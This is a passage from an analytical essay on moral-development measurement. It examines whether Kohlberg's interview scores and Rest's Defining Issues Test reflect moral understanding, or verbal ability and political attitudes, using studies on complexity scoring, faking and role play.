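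Dawson and another colleague scored 219 entries in Kohlberg's manual for complexity. From the mixed Stage 2/3 up to Stage 5, the entries corresponded well to the expected orders of complexity. The link with complexity is therefore already in Kohlberg's criteria, and a scorer who followed them perfectly and was not swayed by eloquence would still tend to give higher stages to more complex arguments.

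The lower stages fitted less well, with about a quarter of the entries for Stages 1 and 2 coming out one order too high. When the same two researchers compared the systems on 637 interviews, the scores were within half an order of each other 84 to 89 percent of the time from Stage 3 upwards, but only 50 to 61 percent at the concrete and abstract orders. Dawson blames Kohlberg's definitions. The youngest boys Kohlberg studied were ten, when many children are already forming abstract ideas, so he had little chance to observe less advanced reasoning.

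### Eight scorers thinking aloud

Dawson also wanted to know how scorers with such different instructions could agree. She gave eight experts 42 passages from interviews and asked them to explain their thinking as they scored. Two used Kohlberg's and Armon's systems, and the other six used hierarchical complexity. Dawson asked which words they noticed, what they inferred from those words, and why a passage didn't belong one stage higher or lower. Three experts scored all 42 passages, and the rest scored between 18 and 40.

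In one passage, an interviewer asks whether someone could have a good life without a good education. The person thinks so, but says that life would be "richer" with education, since "your mind would be open to a lot more things". All eight experts put this at the formal order, or Stage 3, but for quite different reasons. One Kohlbergian thought the speaker saw education as adding things to a life without transforming it. A complexity scorer at first took "richer" to mean having more money, which would have been a concrete idea. She then noticed that the speaker had connected "richer" to having an open mind, and decided that this linked two abstract ideas in a simple logical relation.

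Her mistake shows that complexity scoring depends on content more than its description suggests. She had to understand what "richer" meant before she could decide how abstract it was. She also checked whether the speaker had considered society's point of view, much as a Kohlbergian would. Dawson noticed that some of the most experienced scorers skipped parts of the logical analysis and relied on features they had learned to associate with an order of complexity.

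More important for the objection about articulateness, both kinds of scorer withheld a higher score for the same reason. The Kohlbergian said that "richer life" and "open mind" could be higher-stage ideas if the speaker had fully worked them out, but that the fragment didn't show this. The complexity scorer looked for the same evidence and found none. The speaker may have had more in mind, but scorers in both systems give no credit for ideas a person doesn't spell out, so the two scores can agree perfectly and still both be too low for an inarticulate speaker.

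The agreement was also looser than it appears from the headline figure. The two groups' scores were within one order of each other 97.6 percent of the time, but this measure counts Stage 3 and Stage 4 as agreement, even though the two stages are far apart in Kohlberg's theory. The scores were within half an order 71.4 percent of the time on average, and 42 percent of the time for the pair that agreed least.

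When the groups differed, complexity scores were usually higher. They were higher on average for 57 percent of the passages and lower for 19 percent. Dawson states the reverse at one point in her discussion, but the counts fit her explanation better. She suggests that Kohlberg's system requires particular moral content as well as a complex argument, in which case some complex arguments would not earn the matching moral stage. She adds that the moral stage score could be the higher one when someone repeats an advanced idea without the reasoning behind it, since a scorer who is matching concepts might credit the idea.

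Ordinary scorers would probably agree less than these did. The two Kohlbergians had studied with Kohlberg and helped develop the scoring systems. They worked without the manual and relied on the structural principles behind it, so their approach was closer to that of the complexity scorers from the start. Dawson also acknowledges that her questions may have influenced some of the scores.

### What the agreement would imply

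Dawson concludes that the scoring systems mainly measure hierarchical complexity, and that the remaining variance is too small to support the claim that moral reasoning has its own structure. This seriously challenges Kohlberg's view that moral stages are distinct from stages of logical thought, though not independent of them. If she is right, a high moral score mostly reflects a general ability to build complex arguments, which the interview tests with moral dilemmas such as Heinz's.

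The evidence suggests that interview scores follow two components of articulateness, abstraction and the organisation of ideas, which are also the hardest to separate from moral understanding. It does not establish that scorers reward vocabulary. "The right to life takes precedence" is no more complex than "life matters more than things", and a complexity scorer should give a string of unconnected assertions a low score even if it contains long words.

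Complexity scoring might disadvantage plain speakers even more than Kohlberg's method does. The plain speaker who thought the whole town would be wrong to side with the druggist named no principle, so a scorer looking for levels of abstraction would have to supply one. Kohlberg's scorer at least has instructions to consider the speaker's social perspective.

The agreement also doesn't show that complexity and moral quality are the same. An official could defend a caste system with a detailed account of how its duties, privileges and punishments support one another, and a complexity scorer could reasonably call that systematic, however cruel the result. Few people make such arguments in a research interview about Heinz, so a correlation of .92 among ordinary people is weak evidence that the scores would still agree when a complex argument serves a bad end. To test that, researchers would have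 to find or write such arguments and have both kinds of scorer judge them.

### Other people, other tests

Other tests share this problem with Kohlberg's interview. The psychologist Jane Loevinger measured ego development, roughly a person's maturity in understanding themselves and others, by having people complete unfinished sentences. She wanted psychologists to check whether each of their tests was more than a bad intelligence test under another name. Her own did fairly well. In the meta-analysis *Intelligence and Maturity*, ego level was still significantly related to other measures in 94 percent of the statistical tests that controlled for intelligence.

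This is encouraging for tests scored from free text, but "significant" only means that a relation was probably not zero, and it could still be small. Controlling for intelligence also doesn't control for how much people write. A completion that brings together two conflicting feelings usually needs more words than one that mentions a single feeling, so longer answers would probably score higher even if scorers ignored length. To test whether length itself affects scores, a researcher could pad some answers without adding ideas and see if their scores rose.

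A more direct approach is to look at people whose language is limited for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. An adult who can produce only a few words at a time after a stroke, but still follows much of what others say, might give almost no scorable answers in Kohlberg's interview, even if they had done well in it a month earlier. Nobody would infer that the stroke had lowered their moral stage. The case shows that loss of speech can lower a score by itself, though it doesn't show how much smaller differences in fluency matter among healthy people.

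Deaf adolescents are a harder case because many have hearing parents who don't sign fluently, so they learn a full language late. Interviewing them in sign language would remove the disadvantage of answering in spoken or written English. If they then scored as high as hearing adolescents, we could attribute lower scores in English to the language of the test. If they still scored lower, we wouldn't know why, because children who learn language late also miss years of arguments about fairness, which may be part of how people learn to reason morally.

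People with intellectual disabilities usually have limits in both language and reasoning, which makes the two hard to separate. A researcher could compare adults with intellectual disabilities to children who have the same vocabulary. If the adults scored higher, they would presumably have learned something from experience that vocabulary doesn't capture. Equal scores would be ambiguous, since the adults might understand more than the children but lack the words to show it. Using pictures or offering a choice between short spoken reasons would help, as long as the choices weren't too hard to remember.

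## Does choosing among written statements remove the problem?

James Rest and his colleagues designed the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in the early 1970s so that people could respond to moral dilemmas without explaining themselves. People read twelve short statements about a dilemma, rate how important each one is, and then rank the four that matter most. *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) reports that Kohlberg supported the attempt but teased Rest's group that getting a moral score out of a multiple-choice test was like alchemy. Since people don't compose an answer, they neither lose credit for hesitating nor gain it for speaking fluently. But they still have to read the statements, and they may pick some because they sound impressive.

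### From rankings to a score

The original test uses six stories, including the one about Heinz. In the others, a neighbour wonders whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life, a principal considers stopping a student newspaper, a dying patient asks a doctor for medicine that may be fatal, a store manager considers hiring a minority applicant whom customers would dislike, and students consider protesting against the Vietnam War.

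A Stage 3 item about Heinz is whether it is only natural for a loving husband to care so much that he would steal. A Stage 4 item is whether the community's laws will be upheld, and a postconventional item is whether the law is getting in the way of the most basic claim of any member of society. Because the items are questions, people can think one important whether or not they would steal the drug.

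The usual score, the P score, depends only on the rankings. The item a person ranks first in a story is worth 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. Each story is therefore worth 10 points, and the whole test 60. The P score is the percentage of those points that go to postconventional items. The rankings below are invented.

| Story | Ranks the person gave to postconventional items | Points |
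|---|---|---|
| Heinz | First and fourth | 5 |
| Escaped prisoner | Second | 3 |
| Newspaper | First and third | 6 |
| Doctor | Third and fourth | 3 |
| Store manager | Second | 3 |
| Student protest | First | 4 |
| Total | | 24 |

This person's P score is 24 ÷ 60, or 40 percent, usually written as 40. The score measures how much weight the person gives to the highest kinds of reasoning rather than placing them at a stage, because Rest's group thought that people use several kinds at once and gradually rely more on the higher ones. In 1997 the group introduced a second index, N2, which combines the P score with a measure of how far the person rates postconventional items above those from Stages 2 and 3.

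The highest possible P score is 95, because some stories have fewer than four postconventional items. A score of 95 corresponds to 57 points out of 60, which is possible only if at least 21 of the 72 items are postconventional. Someone who ranked the items at random would therefore score about 29 on average.

*DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) reports average P scores for students at four levels of education: 23.0 for ninth graders, 28.7 for new college students, 33.7 for those finishing college and 53.9 for graduate and professional students. The new college students scored about what blind ranking would produce, though they probably weren't ranking blindly. The ninth graders scored lower than that, which suggests they preferred other items to the postconventional ones. A score in the high twenties is therefore poor evidence that someone understands postconventional ideas, but chance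 doesn't explain an average of 54.

### Items that only sound lofty

Rest's group foresaw that some people would choose statements for how they sound, so they mixed in a few that sound grand but mean nothing. One item on Heinz is whether "the essence of living is more encompassing than the termination of dying". Researchers total the ranking points for these items separately and discard the questionnaire if the total passes a set limit. They also check for careless answers, such as ratings that contradict the rankings.

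Together, the checks can remove a lot of people. Of the 200 students in the 1999 study, 46 failed the original checks and only 8 failed a revised set. Rest and his colleagues wondered whether they had thrown out too many people in trying to catch bogus answers.

The lofty items detect people who will choose anything that sounds deep. They are less effective at detecting a reader who can tell that the line about the essence of living is empty but still prefers "the most basic claim of any member of society" because it sounds like something a thoughtful person would say. This reader may have no idea what the claim is or why it should override the law.

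Discarding people also creates a problem, because weak readers are presumably more likely to mistake a meaningless item for a profound one. If these readers would have had low P scores, removing them will make the link between verbal ability and DIT scores weaker in the remaining sample than among everyone who took the test.

### Why the DIT and the interview disagree

Kohlberg's interviewers rarely heard postconventional reasoning in any country. This was awkward for his theory, because he defined the whole sequence of stages by reference to the highest ones. Researchers who use the DIT find such reasoning far more often.

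Rest, Narvaez and colleagues explain the difference in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (1999) by comparing recognition with production. Most people would struggle to recall their telephone number from ten years ago but could probably pick it out of a list of five. Similarly, people may recognise a moral consideration they could not have put into words. Kohlberg assumed people can explain how they reach their judgments, but Rest's group think they often can't.

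Narvaez and Bock (2002), in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*, argue that scoring high in the interview requires explaining one's reasoning logically and coherently, and that training in moral philosophy helps with this more than everyday life does. The DIT measures what people understand when the statements are already written for them. They accept that interviews are useful for measuring how well people can produce an argument, but they think the DIT comes closer to the understanding, much of it tacit, that drives most people's decisions.

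Choosing among written statements would help the plain speaker who defended Heinz with "She'd die, and all the other fellow loses is money." The speaker could recognize that reasoning in the item about the most basic claim of any member of society and rank it first, so a scorer wouldn't have to infer the principle.

Rest and colleagues attribute this to the item activating a schema, a general pattern of knowledge built up from experience. Each item states just enough of an argument to activate the schema, and the reader fills in the rest. People without the schema should find the item confusing or unconvincing and rate it low. If the test works this way, ranking a postconventional item first requires at least some prior understanding.

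Critics can argue that the same responses may show the DIT giving people credit for statements they could not defend. Studies that Lawrence Walker, Brian de Vries and Sandra Bichard reviewed in 1984 lend this some support. People tended to prefer reasoning from stages above their own, but they could accurately paraphrase statements no more than one stage above. So people seem to favour some ideas they can't restate, which we wouldn't expect if they always rated confusing items low.

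Rest's side can fairly reply that paraphrasing is itself a production task, so a person who understands an idea tacitly would also fail to paraphrase it. But this reply makes the two readings very hard to tell apart. If explaining an idea counts as understanding it, and failing to explain it counts as understanding it tacitly, no paraphrasing test could show that someone had chosen a statement without understanding it.

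Tests of moral comprehension help somewhat. Rest and colleagues report that DIT scores correlate with them in the .60s, so the two share between 36 and 48 percent of their variance. People who score high on the DIT therefore usually understand more. But many individuals could still choose well while understanding little, and a good reader would probably do well on both tests.

One experiment that Rest's group cite as evidence of unconscious knowledge could help their critics. William Kunst-Wilson and Robert Zajonc (1980) flashed drawings of irregular polygons at people too quickly for them to notice what they had seen. When the same people later saw those polygons beside new ones, they couldn't recognise the old ones but liked them better. They could not explain their preference, as Rest's group say, but it came from familiarity, and nobody would say that they tacitly understood why the old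 polygons were better. A student who has often heard teachers talk about basic rights might prefer the DIT's postconventional items for much the same reason.

The gap between the two tests may also arise because they define Stage 5 differently. Rest's group based the DIT's items for Stages 5 and 6 on Kohlberg's descriptions from the early 1970s, then left the test unchanged for over 25 years. Meanwhile, Kohlberg made Stage 5 much harder to reach in the interview. Some of what the DIT counts as postconventional might therefore be Stage 4 under his later rules, whether a person wrote it or only chose it.

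The two tests are also scored differently. An interview scorer assigns a person to a stage only if a good part of the interview is at that stage, but the P score rises whenever a postconventional item is ranked in the top four. Someone can have a P score of 20 on the DIT while giving four-fifths of the points to other considerations. An interviewer would probably not have put that person at Stage 5 even if they were perfectly articulate. So the gap by itself doesn't measure how much postconventional understanding people have but cannot put into words.

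### Sorting the scoring manual's own examples

If people can recognise better reasoning, they should be able to put Kohlberg's stages in order when someone else supplies the words. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) tested this in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* with 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students. They used three sets of nine statements from Kohlberg's scoring manual. One set gave reasons for Heinz to steal, another gave reasons for him not to, and the third was about keeping a promise. Each set had one statement for each of the five stages and one for each step between stages.

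Participants sorted each set of statements from "simplistic" to "wise", whether or not they agreed with the action the statements supported. Every statement in a set argued for the same action, so participants could not sort them by verdict. The researchers also edited the statements to roughly equal length and found no significant correlation between sentence complexity and stage.

The first group of Dutch students came fairly close to Kohlberg's order, with their sortings correlating with it at .59 on average. The average for the Russian eighth graders, who were about fourteen, was .34. Among all participants who also took a multiple-choice moral test by Gibbs and colleagues, those with higher scores tended to sort more accurately, with a correlation of .51. No other order of the stages fitted the data better overall than Kohlberg's.

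Individuals were much less consistent than these averages suggest. Only 2 of the 749 participants put the stages in the same order in all three sets.

The university students could tell the stages apart up to Stage 4 but did not reliably rank Stage 5 above it. The high school students could do so only up to Stage 3. If everyone had sorted the statements by how grand they sounded, and Stage 5 sounded grandest, we would expect even the high school students to rank it highest. Instead, the students seemed able to see what was wrong with simpler reasoning but less able to rank reasoning beyond their own level. Boom and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they think people reach a stage partly by seeing the faults of the one before it.

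The evidence is somewhat difficult to apply to the DIT. The P score depends on how people choose between Stage 4 and postconventional items, which even the university students could not clearly tell apart. The DIT uses different statements, which may make the distinction clearer. If they do, it would still be unclear whether they express the ideas better or give the reader more clues in their wording.

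The check on complexity is also weaker than it looks. With only nine statements in a set, a correlation would have to reach about .67 to be significant, so a fairly strong link between complexity and stage could have gone undetected. And a short, simple sentence can still contain a word like "dignity", from which a reader can tell roughly which stage it belongs to. Walker and colleagues controlled for the difficulty of the language and still found a preference for higher stages, which is better evidence that people were not simply choosing hard words.

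### Lykken's question

The DIT also makes verbal demands. Test-takers need the reading level of a twelve-year-old, which is a modest requirement for adults but concerns only whether they can read the items at all. Rest's group deliberately kept the items short and cryptic, so readers have to work out the rest of the argument themselves. Good tests of reading comprehension measure a similar skill.

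In 1991 the psychologist David Lykken wondered how many of the interesting findings from research on Kohlberg's stages "would remain if verbal intelligence had been partialed out in each case". Sanders and colleagues set out to answer that question for the DIT.

Sanders and colleagues ran two studies with independent groups of intellectually precocious adolescents, all in the top 0.5 percent for ability. The adolescents scored significantly higher on the DIT than others their age and college freshmen four to five years older, much as one would expect if the DIT were a verbal test. The researchers compared verbal ability with other major markers of general intelligence and several further psychological variables, and only verbal ability seemed to account for the gifted group's advantage.

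The gifted adolescents scored higher than the freshmen, who had had several more years of the disagreements that, in Kohlberg's theory, advance moral thinking. Those extra years did not make up for the younger group's verbal ability. But the gifted adolescents may also have gained a better understanding of justice than most freshmen have, through reading and arguing, in which case they deserved the higher scores.

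The participants in the two studies were exceptionally able, which limits what the studies can show about everyone else. Verbal scores usually vary less in such a group than in the population, and this lowers correlations. If verbal ability and the DIT correlated at .50 in the population, the correlation would fall to about .28 in a group selected on verbal ability whose verbal scores were spread half as widely. Verbal ability mattered even among these participants, which would, if anything, strengthen the case of Sanders and colleagues.

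Adolescents of similar age vary little in education and experience, the differences that scores on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) reflect best. Rest and colleagues report that education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variance in DIT scores when a sample includes people with very different amounts of schooling. If the DIT measures something that people learn from working, voting and sitting on committees, a sample of brilliant teenagers would be a poor place to find it, because none of them has done much of that. The studies of such teenagers are good evidence that verbal ability can raise DIT scores considerably without those experiences, but much weaker evidence that nothing else can raise them.

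### Does anything remain?

One way to answer Lykken is to follow the same people over time. Researchers tested 61 older adolescents and young adults from three educational groups in 1977 and again in 1979. As a control, they used Terman's Concept Mastery Test, a difficult test of verbal ability. DIT scores rose over the two years, and the three groups differed both times. Women scored higher than men, but verbal ability accounted for that difference.

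In this study, verbal ability explained one finding but not others. The same people showed no change on Loevinger's sentence-completion test, so the rise in their DIT scores probably wasn't part of a general verbal improvement. But the sample was small, with 61 people in three groups, and they had taken the DIT before. Some may have scored higher because they thought more about the dilemmas after the first test.

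Teaching provides another kind of evidence, because an ethics course should change moral judgment faster than vocabulary. In one review of more than 50 such programmes, dilemma discussions raised DIT scores by .41 of a standard deviation, compared with .09 in the comparison groups. In a study of 114 dental students, training raised P scores and led the students to reject more of the Stage 2 and 3 items. They were already well-educated adults, so an ethics course seems unlikely to have made them much better readers.

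The training could still have taught students what to look for. After several weeks of hearing which considerations an instructor takes seriously, they should find it easier to pick those considerations from a list. They may have learned why the considerations matter, or only that people approve of them in ethics classes. Controlling for verbal ability would not distinguish these two possibilities, because neither requires a larger vocabulary.

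The broadest reply to Lykken is a 1999 review by Stephen Thoma, Darcia Narvaez, James Rest and Pitt Derryberry, *Does Moral Judgment Reduce to Political Attitude or Verbal Ability?* Rest and colleagues claim in their summary of the review that the DIT predicts all seven criteria they use to judge its validity, beyond what verbal ability and general intelligence predict. These criteria include differences between educational groups, gains over time, moral comprehension, the effects of teaching, helpful behaviour and political attitudes.

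If the claim holds up, it answers Sanders and colleagues' main point, since a vocabulary test under another name would not predict all that. But the summary is too loose. Its seventh item is the test's own reliability, and it makes little sense to say that DIT scores predict that. All four reviewers had also worked on the DIT. This doesn't make them wrong, but the same finding from an independent group using the same controls would be more convincing.

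The way Rest's group chose their indexes is a further reason for caution. They tried dozens of ways to turn the ratings and rankings into a score, and kept those that did best on a list of criteria much like this one. One criterion was how well an index separated junior high school students from doctoral students in moral philosophy, two groups that differ enormously in verbal ability. Independence from verbal ability was not among the criteria, so the procedure could easily have favoured an index that depended on it more. In the 1999 study, scores on a revised DIT that used N2 correlated .69 with level of education, compared with .62 for the older test and the P score. Rest and colleagues count this as an improvement. It may well be, but an index that measured reading ability more accurately would probably also have correlated more strongly with education.

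Derryberry, Jones and colleagues (2007) later examined which kind of intelligence matters. In *Assessing the relationship among Defining Issues Test scores*, they gave 117 people the DIT and the Kaufman Adolescent and Adult Intelligence Test, which measures crystallised intelligence (mostly acquired knowledge and verbal skill) separately from fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Crystallised intelligence predicted DIT scores. Fluid intelligence hardly predicted them in the sample as a whole, although the link was stronger for advanced moral judgment.

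This is more consistent with what Sanders and colleagues found than it may seem. DIT scores were associated with the part of intelligence that depends most on words and schooling, and Derryberry and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap was large. But their statistical model also indicated that the two tests provide separate information, and they conclude that the DIT measures something distinct.

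Two tests may overlap a great deal without being the same. But showing that they differ is not enough to show that one measures moral understanding, because the difference could also come from how seriously people took the questionnaire or how familiar they were with classroom talk about rights. The Kaufman scores would not account for either.

*Moral Judgment Developmental Differences between Gifted Youth and College Students* (Derryberry, Wilson and Snyder, 2005) compared 97 gifted adolescents with 140 college students. Besides the DIT, the researchers used scores on the ACT, an American college entrance exam that covers English, reading, mathematics and science. They also measured personality and attributional complexity, which is how elaborately people explain one another's behaviour. The gifted group had advantages in some aspects of each measure.

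That finding complicates the claim that verbal ability alone explains why gifted adolescents do well on the DIT. Someone who sees several possible motives behind the druggist's refusal may judge the dilemma better for that reason. But people who give elaborate explanations also tend to be good with words, and the ACT is too broad to isolate verbal ability.

Choosing among statements removes the need to speak fluently, write at length or think of an argument unaided, but the studies consistently show that it does not remove the link with verbal ability. Their conclusions differ on how much of the DIT's success remains after accounting for that link. The 1999 review is the main support for the view that much of it remains, but some of what remains could reflect people's politics, since DIT scores typically correlate between .40 and .60 with political attitudes.

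## Can people sound more principled than they are?

On the Defining Issues Test, people on the political left tend to score higher than people on the right. Kohlberg's followers can explain this by saying that moral development changes people's politics. The British social psychologist Nicholas Emler suspected instead that respondents on each side were choosing the arguments that people like them use.

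### Answering as a radical

Emler, Renwick and Malone tested this idea in *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation* (1983). They gave the DIT to university students who described themselves as left-wing, moderate or right-wing. The students first answered for themselves, then again as a conservative or a radical would. Answering for themselves, the left-wing students gave more weight to principled (postconventional) items than the others did. But when the right-wing and moderate students answered as a radical, their scores for principled reasoning rose significantly.

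People can't usually raise their score on a test of ability by pretending to be someone else. A student who can't solve an equation still can't solve it when she pretends to be a mathematician. So if right-wing students could find the principled items once they had a reason to, their earlier scores probably reflected what they wanted to endorse, not the limit of what they could understand. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) reject this argument in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* and quote its conclusion: "Moral reasoning and political attitudes are by and large one and the same thing."

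That conclusion is too strong. If the DIT has a reliability of .75 and the measure of politics .80, correcting for measurement error raises the usual correlations of .40 to .60 only to between .52 and .77. The two would then share between 27 and 60 percent of their variance. That is a lot, but two measures of the same thing should share nearly all of it.

The role play shows that a moderate or right-wing student's ordinary score is a poor guide to which items that student can pick out. The student may understand the principled items but think them less important than keeping the law, in which case the ordinary score is too low as a measure of understanding. Or the student may have noticed that radicals talk about basic rights and chosen the items that mention them, with little idea of what they imply, in which case the role-played score is too high. The role play doesn't show that the left-wing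 students were putting on an act when they answered for themselves, since they may have believed every item they ranked first.

### Ability or idiom

Sanders and colleagues argued that high scorers on the DIT are more verbally able. Emler argued that they present themselves in a particular political idiom. A conservative barrister with a large vocabulary should do well on the test if Sanders and colleagues are right, and rather badly if Emler is. The two explanations predict different results in at least three kinds of study.

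| What the researcher does | If scores mainly reflect verbal ability | If scores mainly reflect a political idiom |
|---|---|---|
| Compares left-wing and right-wing people of equal verbal ability | Similar scores | Higher scores on the left |
| Asks right-wing people to answer as a radical | Little or no rise | A clear rise |
| Reminds people of their politics before the test | No change in how closely scores follow politics | Scores follow politics more closely |

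The rise in the 1983 role play belongs in the right-hand column. Rest's group argued against Sanders partly by finding that DIT scores still predict political attitudes after controlling for verbal ability. Emler would expect that result too, so it belongs in the same column.

Both explanations could be partly true, since it takes a fairly good reader to pick an idiom out of twelve cryptic statements. Defending the DIT as a measure of moral understanding would therefore require controlling for verbal ability and politics together. But the over-control problem would then return, because understanding why a law can be unjust may be part of what moves people to the left.

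### Asking people to fake

If the DIT measures how well people understand justice, they should be able to score lower on purpose but not higher. The psychologist Colin McGeorge found this in 1975 when he asked students to fake their answers in both directions. Hau reports a similar result for Chinese junior high school students in *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*. They had to answer as someone with high or low principles of justice would, and neither raised their scores. Hau took this as support for Kohlberg's view that people need the capacity for a higher stage before they can choose it.

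These results seem to contradict Emler's, but the instructions were different. Someone taking the DIT normally has already tried to pick the considerations that matter most morally, so being told to answer as a very just person gives them little reason to change their answers. A conservative who thinks justice requires upholding the law will rank the item about the community's laws first with or without that instruction. But the instruction to answer as a radical tells this person to replace their own idea of justice with someone else's.

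Age matters too, because university students have heard radicals argue and have probably argued back, while a thirteen-year-old may never have done either. Hau's students may have failed because they did not understand principled reasoning, as Hau believes, or because they did not know what it sounds like. People can understand a principle without being able to imitate the language used to argue for it. A better test would ask adolescents of the same age to answer both as a just person and as a radical, and would separately measure how well they understood the items.

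Rest, with Barnett and Evens, disputed Emler's reading of the role play in a 1995 study, *Faking Moral Judgment on the Defining Issues Test*. The developmental view can accommodate a rise in P scores under Emler's instructions. If right-wing university students already understand principled arguments and disagree with them, role play would bring out an ability they already had. But this defence implies that people can understand principled arguments well and still have low P scores. Researchers could then use the score to describe what people prefer, but they would need other evidence before calling a low scorer less developed.

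### What Emler's group took back

Emler, Palmer-Canton and St James (1998) returned to the question with four new studies. In the first, 50 people judged how relevant moral arguments from different stages would be to people of different political persuasions, and their judgments varied with the stage. In the second, 106 people played the part of a local Labour or Conservative party choosing a candidate, and their opinion of the imaginary candidates depended on the kind of moral argument each used. The third, with 61 people, again found that the two kinds of reasoning expressed contrasting political identities, and that this was especially true of conventional reasoning.

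So people infer a speaker's politics from moral arguments. Speakers couldn't use such arguments to present themselves unless listeners did this, but it doesn't show that anyone chooses an argument for that purpose. Listeners can also tell from an accent where a speaker grew up, though few speakers chose their accent to convey that.

In the fourth study, which comes closer to the question, Emler and colleagues made political identity salient for some of the 51 participants and personal identity salient for others. Moral reasoning scores correlated highly with political attitudes in the first condition but not in the second. If a stable level of understanding produced both the scores and the attitudes, reminding people of their politics should make little difference. But the groups were small. If each had about 25 people, an observed correlation of .50 would be compatible with a true correlation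 from about .13 to .75, so the contrast between conditions needs to be repeated with many more people.

Emler and colleagues concluded that the four studies only partly supported their theory. Preference for conventional, Stage 4 reasoning depended on political identity, but principled reasoning might be unrelated to it. They also proposed that the two kinds of reasoning are not successive stages, and that a person could like both or neither.

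This is a real retreat from "one and the same thing", but it helps the P score less than it seems to, because the score comes from rankings and a point given to a Stage 4 item is taken from another item. Suppose two people value the principled items equally. In each of the six stories, both are torn between a Stage 4 item and a principled one for first place, and they rank no other principled item. The first person's politics tip the choice towards the law, so the principled item comes second and earns 3 points. The second person puts it first, which earns 4. Over six stories the totals are 18 and 24 out of 60, or P scores of 30 and 40. The first person's politics alone create this gap, which is twice the five points that separated new college students from those finishing college in the 1999 study by Rest's group.

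Ratings would show this better than rankings, since a person can rate both items as very important. Hau also recommended analysing ratings and rankings together to find out how people approach the test.

Thoma and his colleagues (1999) replied the next year in *What Does the DIT Measure?* They agreed that political reasoning and moral judgment overlap, but denied that political identity could explain DIT scores. They said that Emler's group had shown only that researchers can change the scores by altering how people approach the test, and that this is not direct evidence about the test's validity.

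They are right about the general point. An arithmetic test is still valid even though pupils can get every answer wrong when told to. But pupils can't get more answers right on request, and the 1983 students did something close to that. The objection is also weaker against the fourth study from 1998, which did not depend on impersonation. People nearly always take the DIT in a setting that makes some identity prominent, such as an ethics class or a professional course. If that affects their answers, researchers need to account for it when they compare groups tested in different settings.

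The charge of political bias also spread to other fields. Accounting researchers often use the DIT, and *Morality vs. ideology* (2002) reports an experiment that further supported the charge. The experiment compared separate groups of people, which avoids a weakness of the 1983 design, where the same students answered twice and could remember their earlier choices.

### Opinions on rights in two churches

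Narvaez and her colleagues accepted that moral judgment and ideology go together and asked whether each contributes to people's opinions on public issues. They recruited members of two congregations of about 300 in the same neighbourhood of Minnesota's Twin Cities. One belonged to the liberal United Church of Christ and the other was a conservative American Baptist church.

Besides completing the DIT, members answered questions about how literally they took Christian teaching and placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. The researchers used these measures to predict answers to a 40-item questionnaire about rights, on matters such as abortion, free speech, euthanasia and religion in schools. Moral judgment, politics and religious ideology together had a multiple correlation of .79 with support for civil liberties, accounting for about 62 percent of the variance.

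That is an impressive prediction, but it isn't a strong answer to Emler, because the questionnaire itself measures something close to political attitudes. Its makers kept the 30 controversial items that best separated a group known for backing civil liberties from one that backed them selectively. Narvaez and colleagues give this closeness as a reason for measuring politics with the single five-point item instead of a similar list of policy questions.

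A single item is a crude measure of politics. Two people can both call themselves moderates and disagree about abortion, the police and the Bible. As with verbal ability, DIT scores could therefore improve the prediction even if they measured only politics. A sample of 96 people is also small for separating influences that overlap this much. The researchers received forms from 167 people, and most of those they dropped were over sixty and had apparently found the materials difficult.

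Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test*, cites a 2008 study by Michael Crowson and Teresa DeBacker in which DIT scores predicted socio-moral judgments after controls for political and religious views. This is evidence against the view that the test measures only a person's politics, but its strength depends on how finely the controls measured political views.

Narvaez and her colleagues also explain why the link with politics might exist if the DIT works as intended. People who come to think that authorities must answer for what they do will tend to find liberal positions more appealing. This is plausible, but *Moral judgment personality and attitude to authority* found that adolescents' moral reasoning on the DIT was unrelated to their attitudes to their mothers, fathers, the police or the government. Still, an adolescent who thinks authorities must answer for what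 they do might get on well with her father and think highly of the local police.

They add that postconventional thinking has no necessary connection with the left, and that their definition covers "right-wing communitarian philosophers" such as Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer. Walzer is an odd example, since he edited the socialist magazine *Dissent* for decades. Even if the definition is broad, the test items can still be narrow. Rest anchored the top of the scale with professionals in political science and philosophy, who had the highest P scores, according to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*. The Center now also calculates an index of how far a person takes a humanitarian, liberal view of the dilemmas, which at least lets researchers check whether that view explains a result.

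### Does any single item favour one party?

Han tested each item of the behavioral DIT, a shortened version of the DIT, for political bias. The behavioral DIT keeps three of the dilemmas, including Heinz, and asks eight questions about each. People answer each question by choosing one of three reasons, only one of which is postconventional. The P score is the percentage of the 24 answers that are postconventional.

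Han compared Republicans, Democrats, independents and others among more than 1,400 students at a public university in the southern United States. For each question, he checked whether students at the same overall level of moral reasoning were more likely to choose the postconventional reason in one group than in another. Some differences were statistically significant, as expected in a sample this large, but all were too small to matter in practice. The test as a whole also seemed to measure the same thing in each group.

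This is useful evidence that no question is badly out of line with the rest, but it can't rule out a bias that all 24 questions share. Suppose every postconventional option sounds a little left-wing, so that a Republican is slightly less likely to choose each one. This lowers the Republican's overall score, and the method then compares them with Democrats who scored equally low. No question stands out, because the bias is already in the overall score used for matching. Emler alleged this kind of shared bias. Han also notes that the sample was entirely American, that people reported their own affiliations, and that the original DIT still needs the same check.

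### From Heinz to the drive home

The political studies don't show whether the same person shifts between ways of reasoning without being asked to by a researcher. Dennis Krebs and colleagues examined this in *Structural Flexibility of Moral Judgment* (1991). Sixty people answered two of Kohlberg's dilemmas, plus one about helping someone and one about driving while impaired by alcohol. They had to compose their own reasons.

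People tended to reason at a lower stage about impaired driving than about Kohlberg's dilemmas. Krebs and colleagues saw this as evidence against Kohlberg's claim that each person's stage forms a structured whole, which implies that a person should reason at the same stage, or a neighbouring one, about any moral problem.

Verbal ability can't easily explain the change, because each person had the same vocabulary throughout. They may have spoken in one register about Heinz and another about the car. Heinz's problem sounds like an exam question, and few people have been in his position, but many adults have had a drink and wondered about driving home. The elaborate speaker who put the right to life above property might say of the car, "It's only two miles, and there are never any police on that road."

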